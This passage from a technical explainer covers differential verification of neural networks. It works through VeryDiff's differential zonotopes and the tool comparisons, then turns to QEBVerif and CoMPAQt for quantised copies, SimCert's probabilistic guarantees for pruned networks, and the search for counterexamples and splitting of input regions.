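For z between −1 and 1, this is ½z + ¼ + ¼e_new, which covers all values from ½z to ½z + ½. These values form a parallelogram with an area of 1, twice that of the triangle relaxation, and include negative outputs that no ReLU can produce. This looser relaxation lets the verifier bound a whole network with matrix multiplications instead of linear programs.

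VeryDiff computes a zonotope for each network and a third one, the differential zonotope, for the difference between the two networks. In linear layers, it applies the difference rule above to the centres and coefficients. The rule for a pair of ReLUs depends on whether each is active (its input is never negative), inactive (never positive) or unstable. In the table, x and y are the inputs to the first and second network's ReLU, and d = x − y.

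| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Difference after the ReLUs | New symbol in the differential zonotope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | No |
| Active | Inactive | x | No |
| Inactive | Active | −y | No |
| Active | Active | d | No |
| Unstable | Inactive | ReLU(x), as relaxed in the first network | No |
| Inactive | Unstable | −ReLU(y), as relaxed in the second network | No |
| Unstable | Active | d + ReLU(−x) | Yes |
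| Active | Unstable | d − ReLU(−y) | Yes |
| Unstable | Unstable | Between 0 and d | Yes |

The formulas for an unstable ReLU paired with an active one follow from ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x). If the second ReLU is active, for instance, the difference is x + ReLU(−x) − y, which is d + ReLU(−x).

When both are unstable, the differential zonotope has to contain everything between 0 and d. A zonotope's upper and lower bounds are always parallel, unlike NeuroDiff's. Suppose d lies between l and u:

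- If l is negative and u is positive, the upper bound is λ(d − l) with λ = u/(u − l). The lower bound is a parallel line, lower by the larger of −l and u.
- If d is never positive, the bounds are the constants l and 0.
- If d is never negative (and not always zero), the bounds are d − u and d.

### A worked example

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* uses a small network that we can adapt into a comparison. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons, and no biases. The hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output is the sum of their ReLUs. We use this as the reference network and create the candidate by changing one weight from −1 to −0.9, so its second hidden neuron computes x₁ − 0.9x₂.

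The table gives each formula with its range in brackets, rounded to three decimals. The difference is the reference network's value minus the candidate's.

| | Reference network | Candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | the same | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.5 + 0.5e₂ | the same | 0 |
| Neuron 1 | 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ (0 to 2) | the same | 0 |
| Neuron 2 before the ReLU | 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ (−1 to 1) | 0.05 + 0.5e₁ − 0.45e₂ (−0.9 to 1) | −0.05 − 0.05e₂ (−0.1 to 0) |
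| Neuron 2 after the ReLU | 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃ | 0.263 + 0.263e₁ − 0.237e₂ + 0.237e₄ | −0.05 + 0.05e₅ (−0.1 to 0) |
| Output | 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃ (0 to 2.5) | 1.263 + 0.763e₁ + 0.263e₂ + 0.237e₄ (0 to 2.526) | −0.05 + 0.05e₅ (−0.1 to 0) |

Neuron 1 is always active and identical in both networks, so it adds nothing to the difference. For neuron 2, the old difference is zero and only the weight of x₂ differs. The linear rule gives (−1 − (−0.9)) × x₂ = −0.1x₂, or −0.05 − 0.05e₂.

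Neuron 2 is unstable in both networks. λ is ½ in the reference network and 1/1.9, or about 0.526, in the candidate. We add a new symbol to each network's own zonotope for its error. The difference before the ReLUs is never positive, so afterwards it lies between the constants −0.1 and 0, which we write as −0.05 + 0.05e₅. The output weights are the same in both networks, so the difference passes through unchanged.

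We can now compare three bounds on the output difference:

- Using only the two output ranges, it lies between 0 − 2.526 and 2.5 − 0, or about −2.53 and 2.5.
- Subtracting one network's formula from the other's cancels most of e₁ and e₂, but the unrelated errors e₃ and e₄ remain. The bounds are about −0.526 and 0.5.
- The differential zonotope gives −0.1 and 0.

The last result is exact, since the reference network outputs 2 and the candidate outputs 2.1 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, and they agree when x₂ = 0. The differential zonotope therefore proves ε-equivalence for every ε above 0.1, while simple subtraction proves it only for ε above 0.526.

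The order in which we subtract the networks can affect the bounds. If we subtract the reference network from the candidate, the difference before the ReLUs is 0.1x₂, which is never negative. The rule for that case gives d − 0.1 and d as bounds, so the output difference appears to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. This range is twice as wide as with the opposite order, but that doesn't affect ε-equivalence, which depends only on the largest absolute difference.

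### How many more claims it proves

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with four other tools on ε-equivalence, with ε set to 1. The digit networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the candidate had lost 5% of its neurons. In some input regions every pixel could change by 3 to 6 of the 255 brightness levels, and in others 15 to 24 chosen pixels could take any value. Each tool had two minutes per query.

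| Tool | Collision avoidance, 306 queries: proved | Refuted | Digits, 701 queries: proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |

(NNEquiv and MILPEquiv are earlier tools for comparing networks. MILPEquiv timed out so often on the digits that the researchers stopped after 400 queries.)

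On the digit networks, VeryDiff proved twice as many claims as α,β-CROWN but refuted fewer, probably because it has no strong attack for finding counterexamples. On the queries both tools solved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 517 for digits and 15 for collision avoidance. Teuber and colleagues warn that the digit figure may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN's settings for these networks reserve 80% of its time for refining the bounds on neurons. They consider the numbers of solved queries accurate. However, all the tools ran on a single processor thread, and α,β-CROWN might have solved more queries in two minutes on a graphics card, where it usually runs.

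NeuroDiff's code checks only one output, so it was compared with VeryDiff separately. On this weaker, single-output claim, VeryDiff proved 457 digit queries to NeuroDiff's 410, with a median speedup of 4.5 times. On collision avoidance, VeryDiff proved 169 queries to NeuroDiff's 121 and was 43 times faster.

VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN was larger for confidence-based equivalence. The networks were the particle-jet classifiers, with two to four hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons, and the time limit was ten minutes. VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 queries. Many of these equivalence claims were unlikely to be true, since pruning had reduced some networks' accuracy from about 75% to 35%. Of the other 173 queries, VeryDiff proved 77 and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries that both proved, VeryDiff's median speedup was 325 times.

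The tools in these comparisons differ in many ways besides differential verification. To measure the benefit of differential verification itself, Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff without the differential zonotope, subtracting the two networks' formulas at the end instead. The table shows how many claims each version proved.

| Claim and networks | With the differential zonotope | Without it |
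|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence, collision avoidance | 150 | 149 |
| ε-equivalence, digits, 5% of neurons pruned | 352 | 23 |
| ε-equivalence, digits, 21% or 51% of weights pruned and retrained | 484 | 106 |
| Top-1 equivalence, digits, 5% of neurons pruned | 885 | 895 |
| Top-1 equivalence, digits, 21% or 51% of weights pruned and retrained | 1,401 | 1,433 |
| Confidence-based equivalence, particle jets | 77 | 73 |
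| Confidence-based equivalence, rice varieties, pruned | 236 | 200 |
| Confidence-based equivalence, rice varieties, pruned and retrained | 347 | 339 |

The differential zonotope helped greatly in proving ε-equivalence on digits, especially in larger regions, where the version without it proved almost nothing. It added one proof for the collision-avoidance networks. Those networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input region into small pieces also works well.

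On the particle-jet networks, VeryDiff proved four times as many claims as α,β-CROWN even without the differential zonotope, so most of the full tool's 77-to-18 lead must come from its other parts or from the test conditions. The differential zonotope mainly made VeryDiff faster on these networks, which let it prove equivalence at lower, more useful confidence thresholds.

### Why it slows Top-1 proofs and how a confidence threshold helps

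VeryDiff uses linear programs over the symbols to prove that two networks choose the same class. For each ordered pair of classes k and j, it maximizes the candidate's logit for j minus its logit for k, over points where the reference network's logit for k exceeds every other logit by at least t. The differential zonotope adds constraints that limit how much the two networks' logits can differ. If no maximum is above zero, the networks choose the same class at all these points. Ten classes require 90 linear programs.

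The reference network's lead for k over j is at least t, which is 0 for Top-1 equivalence. For confidence-based equivalence, t is the minimum logit gap implied by the confidence threshold, about 2.197 for a threshold of 0.9. Suppose the differential zonotope shows that the candidate's lead is at most 0.5 smaller than the reference network's. With t = 0, the candidate's lead could be as low as −0.5, so the bound doesn't prove that the candidate ranks k above j. With t = 2.197, the candidate's lead is at least 1.697, so the candidate also ranks k above j.

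To prove Top-1 equivalence from the difference alone, we would have to show that the candidate's lead for k over j is never smaller than the reference network's. If the region also contains inputs that the reference network classifies as j, the lead of j over k must not shrink either, so the two networks would need identical leads throughout the region. Teuber and colleagues point out that this limitation applies to every kind of differential bound, not only to zonotopes.

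Top-1 proofs can still succeed when each network's own bounds are tight enough, but then the differential zonotope adds computation without helping the proof. On queries that both versions of VeryDiff solved, the version with the differential zonotope ran at about 0.8 times the speed of the version without it. It had less time to split the input region, so it also found fewer counterexamples, 53 instead of 74 on the networks with 5% of their neurons pruned.

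The differential zonotope helps most at intermediate confidence thresholds. When the threshold is close to 0.5, the claim is almost the same as Top-1 equivalence. When it is very close to 1, so few inputs remain that the simpler analysis is often enough. The three jet queries that only the simpler analysis proved all had the highest threshold, 0.9999999. At 0.99, the differential zonotope made one proof 677 times faster. Teuber and colleagues suspect that the best threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.9.

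In one example at 0.9, the jet classifier had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and its copy had 10% of those neurons removed and was trained for one more round. With the differential zonotope, VeryDiff proved the claim in five minutes. Without it, VeryDiff timed out after ten minutes, having made four times as many splits and proved the claim on only 19% of the region.

For the same reason, a bound on the difference between the two networks helps prove directional implication only if it proves margin preservation, unless we exempt inputs close to the reference network's decision boundary.

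Differential zonotopes could in principle bound the relative margin, although VeryDiff doesn't use them to prove margin preservation. We would add a final linear layer to both networks that subtracts each of the other logits from the correct one. The usual rule for linear layers would then bound the difference between the two networks' margins. This might help most with quantised networks, whose neurons are nearly identical to those of the original networks.

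### What the networks must have in common

Differential verification compares the networks one layer at a time, so they need the same number of layers. Their widths can differ, because we can pad the narrower layer with neurons that always output zero. The method therefore works on a pruned copy even if whole neurons were removed, but not on a distilled network with fewer layers.

The paired neurons also have to do similar things. Suppose we have two copies of the reference network from the worked example and swap the two hidden neurons in one of them. The networks still compute the same function, but the method now pairs x₁ + x₂ in one network with x₁ − x₂ in the other, and vice versa. Each pair has one active and one unstable ReLU, so each adds a new error symbol with a coefficient of 0.25. Everything else cancels at the output, so the method bounds the difference between −0.5 and 0.5.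 This is no better than subtracting the two networks' formulas, whereas the original pairing gives exactly zero.

In this case we could reorder the neurons, but two networks trained from different random starting points may have no good pairing of neurons. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff compared networks with copies whose weights had only been rounded, which is close to the best case.

Teuber and colleagues tested small networks that distinguish two varieties of rice. When the absolute differences between the two networks' weights added up to less than 20, the differential zonotope often made proofs more than 100 times faster. The speedup was much smaller when the total was above 100. Heavier pruning and more retraining both increase the total. Even so, on the digit networks with 21% or 51% of the weights pruned and the rest retrained, the differential zonotope more than quadrupled the number of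 ε-equivalence proofs.

The speedups were also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two. Each additional layer adds weights that can differ between the networks, and its relaxation adds error to the differential zonotope as well as to the two ordinary ones. Teuber and colleagues suggest that anyone planning to verify equivalence should make networks wider instead of deeper.

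All the networks in these experiments were fully connected. Paulsen and Wang say their method can be extended to convolutional layers but leave this to future work. The difference rules would still apply, though storing a symbol for every unstable neuron could take a lot of memory.

### Two inputs to one network

TwoSafe, a tool from June 2026, uses differential zonotopes to compare one network's outputs on two nearby inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* describes how the tool proves that a network gives the same class to any two inputs that differ by at most ε in each coordinate, provided the network is confident enough. Because the inputs differ, the tracked difference no longer starts at zero.

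The two inputs must stay close together without having to be equal. TwoSafe writes each input using one symbol shared by both and a separate symbol with a small coefficient. With only shared symbols, the inputs would always be equal and the proof would miss violations, while entirely separate symbols would leave the verifier with no record of how the inputs are related. For values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the inputs are 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ and 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃. Each can take any value from 0 to 1, and their difference, 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃, is at most 0.1 in either direction.

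Researchers had previously proved such claims only for networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe proved the claim for an activity-recognition network with 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs in 1.4 seconds, with ε = 0.001 and a confidence threshold of 0.6. That network's training had penalised large weights, which tends to make verification easier. On a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, the confidence threshold affected proof time as much as it does when comparing two networks. The proof took 182 seconds at a threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7, and at 0.6 TwoSafe timed out after two hours.

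## Comparing networks that differ in number format or shape

Differential verification works best when each neuron in one network has a close counterpart in the other. Quantisation and pruning both disrupt this correspondence. A fully quantised network stores both its weights and its neurons' outputs as small whole numbers, so it rounds again at every layer. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, which leaves some neurons in the reference network without a counterpart.

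Suppose a quantised neuron has eight bits and a step of 0.1, so it can output 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 25.5. Within this range, rounding changes a value by at most half a step, so 3.72 becomes 3.7. Larger values are clipped to 25.5, so 30 becomes 25.5, and there is no limit to how large this error can be. A quantised ReLU therefore rises in steps from 0 to a fixed maximum, whereas an ordinary ReLU consists of two straight pieces and has no maximum.

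### Bounding the error from quantisation

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff handle quantised weights but not quantised neuron outputs. In a small example from *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022), the largest error over an input region is 0.044 when only the weights are quantised and 0.067 when the neuron outputs are too, so a bound that accounts only for the weights can be too small when both are quantised.

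QEBVerif tries to prove that the two networks' logits for the predicted class differ by less than ε on every whole-number input within a radius r of a sample. It first propagates bounds on the difference layer by layer, widening them by half a step in each direction wherever the quantised network rounds. If the bounds are too wide, it solves the problem exactly.

The example network has two hidden neurons, which compute 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂ and −0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂. After the ReLUs, the output is 0.3 times the first neuron plus 0.7 times the second. The copy rounds to multiples of 0.25, so its hidden weights are 1.25, −0.25, −0.75 and 0.75, and its output weights are 0.25 and 0.75. In the original, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. QEBVerif bounds the copy's value minus the original's as follows:

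1. The original divides each whole-number input by 15 and the copy divides it by 16. The difference therefore starts between −0.05 and −0.025 for x₁ and between −0.0375 and −0.0125 for x₂.
2. For the first hidden neuron, the rule for linear layers gives a difference between −0.069 and 0.008. Rounding can add or subtract up to 0.125, which widens this to between −0.194 and 0.133. For the second neuron, the same steps give −0.204 to 0.123.
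3. The first neuron is active in both networks, so its bounds stay the same. The second neuron's value in the original is at most 0.2, so the copy's can't be more than 0.2 lower, and its bounds become −0.2 to 0.123.
4. The output layer doesn't round. Its difference lies between −0.245 and 0.118.

The region contains only 49 whole-number inputs, so we can also check every one of them.

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
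|---|---|
| Separate intervals | −0.354 to 0.330 |
| Difference propagation | −0.245 to 0.118 |
| All 49 inputs | −0.152 to 0.002 |

Rounding in the hidden layer accounts for about two-thirds of the width that difference propagation gives. The claim is true with ε = 0.2, but difference propagation can't prove it.

For such cases, QEBVerif encodes both networks as a mixed-integer program and searches for an input where their outputs differ by at least ε. This stage takes much longer than propagation. In theory, rounding doesn't make the search harder, since *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that verification against linear claims stays in NP when the network is quantised.

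Zhang and colleagues tested 2,700 claims about fully connected networks for collision avoidance and digit recognition, allowing an hour for each. Propagation alone proved 60.2% of them. QEBVerif settled 85.7% with the exact stage, and 88.6% when the solver also received the difference bounds on hidden neurons as constraints. They left their largest digit network, with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, out of the exact stage. Propagation proved 27 of 150 claims about its 8-bit copy, taking about four and a half minutes each, while computing intervals separately for the two networks proved none.

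The best way to propagate the difference depends on the number of bits. QEBVerif can keep either an interval for each neuron or a formula in terms of the inputs. For the smallest regions on a collision-avoidance network, at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits, QEBVerif proved 0, 10, 24 and 25 of 25 claims with formulas, and 15, 5, 0 and 0 with intervals. At 4 bits the rounding errors are large and grow from layer to layer in the formulas, but intervals benefit from the ceiling of 3.75 on each hidden neuron's output.

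These proofs don't guarantee that the copy chooses the same class, because they bound only one logit. The values of ε for the digit networks were large, from 1 to 8, so even bounds on every logit would guarantee the same choice only if the top logit exceeded the next highest by at least 2.

A newer method, presented in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026), propagates zonotopes through the two networks separately. It describes rounding and clipping in a single step, which adds one error symbol per neuron instead of two. With linear constraints added to the zonotopes, its error bounds on collision-avoidance networks were on average 70–85% narrower than those from QEBVerif's formulas in the two smallest regions, but QEBVerif's bounds were tighter in larger regions. Without the constraints, the zonotope method was nearly 300 times faster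 than QEBVerif's formulas and still gave reasonable bounds.

### A threshold that the device can check

*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) compares the networks' chosen classes directly, over every possible input instead of a small region. Its tool, CoMPAQt, considers the inputs that a quantised network assigns to a class c but the original assigns to another class. It looks for the largest lead that c's logit has over the next-highest logit in the quantised network on these inputs, and uses that lead as the threshold for c. Whenever the quantised network chooses c with a lead above the threshold, the original chooses c too.

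Confidence-based equivalence also uses a threshold, but we choose it in advance and apply it to the reference network. CoMPAQt computes its threshold and applies it to the candidate network, so a device can check the threshold without running the reference network.

In the paper's small example, when the second input is held at 0, the original network's logits are ReLU(0.9x − 0.63) and 0.01, where x is the first input. It chooses class 1 when x is above 0.711. The 4-bit copy rounds to multiples of 1/15, and its first logit jumps from 0 to 0.067 at x = 0.7.

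| x | Original's logits | Copy's logits | Copy's lead | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.705 | 0.0045 and 0.01 | 0.067 and 0.01 | 0.057 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.045 and 0.01 | 0.067 and 0.01 | 0.057 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.09 and 0.01 | 0.133 and 0.01 | 0.123 | Yes |

The networks disagree only for x between 0.7 and 0.711. The copy's lead there is 0.057, so 0.057 is the threshold for class 1. The input 0.8 passes, but 0.75 fails even though the networks agree on it, because the copy produces the same output for 0.75 as for 0.705, where the networks disagree.

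CoMPAQt computes the thresholds with a mixed-integer program. Describing an 8-bit neuron exactly takes ten yes-or-no variables, compared with one for an ordinary ReLU. CoMPAQt removes eight of them by letting the neuron's output lie anywhere within half a step of the unrounded value, and often removes the variable for the ceiling as well. This relaxation can make a threshold too high but never too low. If the solver runs out of time, CoMPAQt uses the best upper bound found so far, which is also never too low.

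CoMPAQt also limits how far each quantised neuron's value can be from that of its counterpart in the other network. It gets these limits from difference propagation and short optimisation runs. On a 16-bit network that predicts credit-card defaults, adding the limits lowered the average threshold from 5.54 to 0.23. The relaxation then cut the computing time from about an hour and a half to half an hour without raising the threshold.

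### What to do below the threshold

An input below the threshold needs a second opinion. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen propose two ways to get one.

Adaptive precision refinement uses versions of the same network with more and more bits. Suppose the thresholds for a class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit version chooses that class with a lead of 2. That lead is below the 8-bit threshold, and the 12-bit version's lead would probably be below its threshold too, so the device skips to the 16-bit version. If that version's lead is above its threshold, the device accepts its answer. Otherwise it runs the original network. The final answer therefore matches the original network's for every possible input.

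The average amount of computation was 3.8 times lower than the original's. This figure counts a multiplication as the square of its number of bits and doesn't measure time or energy. The table shows the results for three networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons.

| | Income | Credit default | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test inputs where the 8-bit copy agrees with the original | 98.7% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
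| Test inputs above the 8-bit threshold | 64.1% | 80.8% | 14.0% |
| Test inputs above the 12-bit threshold | 96.3% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| Cost reduction, starting at 8 bits | 4.8 times | 6.2 times | 2.7 times |
| Cost reduction, starting at 12 bits | 3.7 times | 3.9 times | 3.2 times |

On digits, the 8-bit copy disagreed with the original on 1.3% of test images, but 86% of all test images fell below the threshold. The threshold covers every possible input, so it has to allow for the worst one, which may look nothing like a digit. Starting at 12 bits takes less computation on digits, because most 8-bit runs are wasted.

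Refinement saves computation but not memory, since the device has to store the original network and all its quantised versions, so it can't be used on a heart monitor with no room for the original. A proposed alternative for such devices is an ensemble of low-bit networks, trained from different random seeds and each with its own thresholds. The device tries them in turn and returns the first answer above its threshold. If none is, it returns the first network's answer with a warning.

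The ensemble gave a guaranteed answer for 99.994% of test inputs and used 4.1 times fewer computing resources than the original. But this guarantee is weaker, because when the second network in the ensemble passes its threshold, its answer is only guaranteed to match that of its own full-precision version, which may disagree with the reference network.

Rare disagreements can matter a lot when each decision affects the next input. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen simulated 10,000 flights with a collision-avoidance system that makes one decision per second for 300 seconds. The aircraft's path differed from the original's by an average of 72,104 feet (almost 14 miles) with 8-bit networks, and still by 4,669 feet with 16-bit networks. A version of adaptive refinement produced paths identical to the original's with about a sixth of the computation.

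### Pairing neurons after pruning

Removing a neuron deletes a row of weights from its own layer and a column from the next. The neurons after it move up one place, so a verifier that pairs neurons by position would compare the wrong ones. The padding neuron, which has a row of zero weights and a zero bias, therefore has to go where the removed one was.

For example, suppose the reference network outputs 2h₁ + 0.5h₂ + h₃ and pruning removes the second hidden neuron. The candidate then outputs 2h₁ + h₃, which is the same as giving h₂ a weight of zero. Subtracting the two outputs cancels the other terms and leaves 0.5h₂. If h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2, the outputs differ by at most 0.1.

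*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses a variant of this padding. It keeps the missing neuron's original weights and forces its output to 0, instead of setting the weights to zero. Every weight difference in the layer is then zero, and the only new error is the output the removed neuron would have had. This works only if the remaining weights are unchanged. If engineers retrain the network after pruning, the verifier has to use the general difference rule, which includes the weight differences.

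VeryDiff had already compared digit-recognition networks with versions missing 5% of their neurons before Li and colleagues presented padding as a way to overcome the limits of earlier differential verifiers.

Padding restores the neurons' positions, but pruning can still change how similar the remaining neurons are to the originals. *MUC-G4* (2025), which reuses parts of the original network's proof for compressed copies, found that these parts carried over well to quantised networks. Pruned networks often needed a search that took more computation, because of this change in similarity.

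### Guarantees for most inputs

SimCert's guarantee is weaker than ε-equivalence, because it allows the networks to differ by more than ε on a small share of inputs. We choose an error tolerance ε, a level γ and a probability distribution for the inputs in the region. SimCert then tries to prove that

P(|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε) ≥ γ.

The inputs have to vary independently. If the distribution is uniform, the claim means that the networks' outputs stay within ε of each other on at least a fraction γ of the region's volume. Li and colleagues call γ a confidence level, but it is unrelated to softmax and doesn't come from random testing.

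SimCert first uses difference propagation to find two linear functions L and U of the input x such that the difference between the networks' outputs always lies between L(x) and U(x). It then bounds how often U exceeds ε and how often L falls below −ε, and subtracts both bounds from 1.

For this step, Li and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality. If Z is a random quantity with variance σ² that never strays more than M from its mean, the probability that it exceeds its mean by at least t is at most

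exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

PROVEN, an earlier tool for single networks, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which takes account of the range of Z but not its variance.

In the paper's example, a single input x is uniform between −1 and 1, ε is 0.5, L(x) = 0.09x − 0.45 and U(x) = 0.03x + 0.40.

- U has a mean of 0.40, so t = 0.1. Its variance is 0.03²/3 = 0.0003, and M = 0.03. Bernstein's inequality gives exp(−0.01/0.0026), or about 0.021.
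- L has a mean of −0.45, so t = 0.05. Its variance is 0.09²/3 = 0.0027, and M = 0.09. The inequality gives exp(−0.0025/0.0084), or about 0.743.

The networks therefore stay within 0.5 of each other on at least 1 − 0.021 − 0.743 = 23.6% of the inputs. A worst-case proof using the same linear functions fails because L falls to −0.54 at x = −1, but it would succeed with ε = 0.54.

| Method | Inputs guaranteed to stay within 0.5 |
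|---|---|
| Worst-case proof | No guarantee |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 13.9% |
| Bernstein's inequality | 23.6% |
| Exact calculation from L and U | 77.8% |

With one input, we don't need either inequality. U never exceeds 0.43, and L stays above −0.5 whenever x is above −0.556, which is 77.8% of the time.

The inequalities are more useful with many inputs, because independent changes partly cancel. Suppose U is the sum of 100 independent inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1 and multiplied by 0.01. In the worst case U is 1, but by Bernstein's inequality it exceeds 0.3 with probability at most 0.003%.

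This calculation uses the form of Bernstein's inequality for sums, in which M is the largest deviation of a single term, here 0.01. The theorem in *SimCert* uses the largest deviation of the whole sum, which is 1, and would show only that U exceeds 0.3 on at most 65% of the inputs. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 1.1%, so Bernstein's gives a tighter bound here only in the form for sums.

Li and colleagues tested SimCert on a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, varying 30 random pixels. The table shows the largest radius for which each method could prove the claim. The worst-case results come from NeuroDiff, and the other two columns are for γ = 99.99%.

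| Pruned | ε | Worst case | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Gain of Bernstein over worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 | 9% |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 | 17% |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 | 19% |

Giving up certainty on 0.01% of the inputs therefore increased the radius by 9% to 20%. (The radii in different rows aren't comparable, because ε grows with the amount of pruning.)

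### What a probabilistic guarantee gives up

A 99.99% guarantee over the box around a recorded heartbeat can miss the most important inputs, because in high dimensions they can occupy a tiny share of the volume. Each heartbeat has 320 input values, so a smaller box that reaches 0.97δ in each direction instead of δ has only 0.006% of the original volume. The guarantee could therefore hold even if the networks differed by more than ε everywhere in the smaller box, including at the recorded beat.

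The guarantee also depends on the inputs varying independently. Suppose the 100 inputs in the example all rise and fall together, as neighbouring ECG values do when the baseline drifts. U then equals the shared input and exceeds 0.3 in 35% of cases instead of 0.003%.

If any input violates the tolerance, an attacker can search for it, however rare it is. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on networks that run on encrypted data. These networks replace each ReLU with a polynomial that is accurate only within a certain range, which engineers usually estimate from sample inputs. By searching for small changes that push a neuron out of its range, Kern and colleagues corrupted the output for about 47% of ordinary inputs to a CIFAR-10 network. They then used differential verification to prove ranges and error bounds that hold for every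 input.

A probabilistic guarantee can distinguish between candidates that all fail a worst-case proof. If one copy exceeds the tolerance on at most 0.5% of inputs and another on at least 10%, the first is the better replacement when inputs vary through random noise. Applying this to a wearable monitor requires first measuring the sensor's noise and checking that the assumed distribution fits it.

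## When the verifier gives no answer

A verifier can fail to prove a claim because the claim is false or because the relaxation is too loose. If the claim is false, no amount of refinement will produce a proof. If the relaxation is too loose, a little refinement may be enough. Running a network takes far less time than bounding it, so it makes sense to look for a counterexample before refining anything:

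1. Search the region with an attack.
2. Run every suspicious input through both networks, including the worst point of the relaxation.
3. If none of them violates the claim, refine the relaxation and try the proof again.

### Searching for a counterexample

To find a counterexample to directional implication, an attack has to keep the reference network correct while pushing the candidate towards a rival class j. An ordinary attack on the candidate may instead find an input that both networks get wrong, which isn't a counterexample. One way to meet both conditions is to maximise the minimum of −M′ⱼ(x) and all the reference network's margins. This minimum is positive exactly when x is a counterexample for that rival.

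In the earlier example, the reference network's margin is 2x + 0.5 and the candidate's is 2x + 0.3. The score is highest at x = −0.2, where the reference network's margin is 0.1 and the candidate's is −0.1, so the implication is false. The constrained linear program returns x = −0.25, where the candidate's margin is −0.2 and the reference network's is 0. This input isn't a counterexample, but a slightly larger x is. The relaxation's worst points are therefore good places to start an attack.

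When we run a suspicious input through both networks, there are three possible outcomes for directional implication:

- The reference network is right and the candidate is wrong. The claim is false, and the search is over.
- Both are right. The relaxation is too loose at this input, but the claim may still fail elsewhere.
- The reference network is wrong. The input has no bearing on the claim, whatever the candidate does.

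An attack that finds no counterexample still gives an upper bound on the minimum relative margin. If the relaxation shows that the margin is at least −0.5 and the lowest value an attack can find is 0.3, the true minimum lies between the two. The claim is then probably true with a minimum well above zero, so refinement is worth the time. If the attack gets down to 0.01, the claim holds by at most 0.01, if it is true at all, and a proof will need very tight bounds.

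Somebody also has to decide whether a counterexample matters. Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020), in *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*, show three counterexamples for a small digit-recognition network and its pruned copies. They found one by searching all possible images and dismiss it as irrelevant in practice. Another is close to real training images and looks to them like a zero. The original network classifies it as 0 and the copy as 6. The last is somewhat further from the training images. The original classifies it as 5 and the copy as 0, and they consider the original wrong. All three violate Top-1 equivalence, but the last doesn't violate directional implication.

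Simple sampling can find counterexamples that a verifier misses. To test how well tools find counterexamples, Teuber and colleagues sampled random inputs in 2021 until they had 900 on which two networks disagreed, and drew a region around each. With two minutes per region, their tool NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890 of them, and a mixed-integer solver found one in at most 315. But the centre of every region was a counterexample, so running both networks on the centres would have found one in all 900 almost instantly.

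### Splitting the input region

If the attack finds nothing, the simplest refinement is to cut the box into smaller boxes and prove the claim in each. The neurons have narrower ranges in a smaller box, so fewer of them are unstable.

Splitting input ranges works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of 10 inputs gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boxes, which the verifier can check in less than two minutes at a tenth of a second each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits. Halving only some of them doesn't help much. If a neuron weights all its inputs equally, halving one of 10 narrows the neuron's range by 5%, while halving 30 of 3,072 narrows it by only 0.5% and already produces more than a billion boxes.

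The size of the problem depends on how many inputs can vary. VeryDiff refines its proofs only by halving boxes, and it ignores fixed inputs, so a digit image with 15 to 24 free pixels is a fairly small problem for it. It also estimates how strongly each input affects the output bounds before choosing which input's range to halve.

Even with few inputs, halving boxes may never finish. Suppose two identical neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. As in the earlier triangle example, the relaxation allows one output to fall ½ below the other. Halving both input ranges gives four boxes. In two of them, the sign of x₁ − x₂ is fixed and the difference is exactly 0. The other two lie along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where the relaxation still allows a shortfall of ¼. Each further round halves the shortfall and doubles the number of boxes on the diagonal. After six rounds, there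 are 64 diagonal boxes and the shortfall is below 0.01, but it never reaches 0. This is why Teuber and colleagues can't guarantee that VeryDiff is complete.

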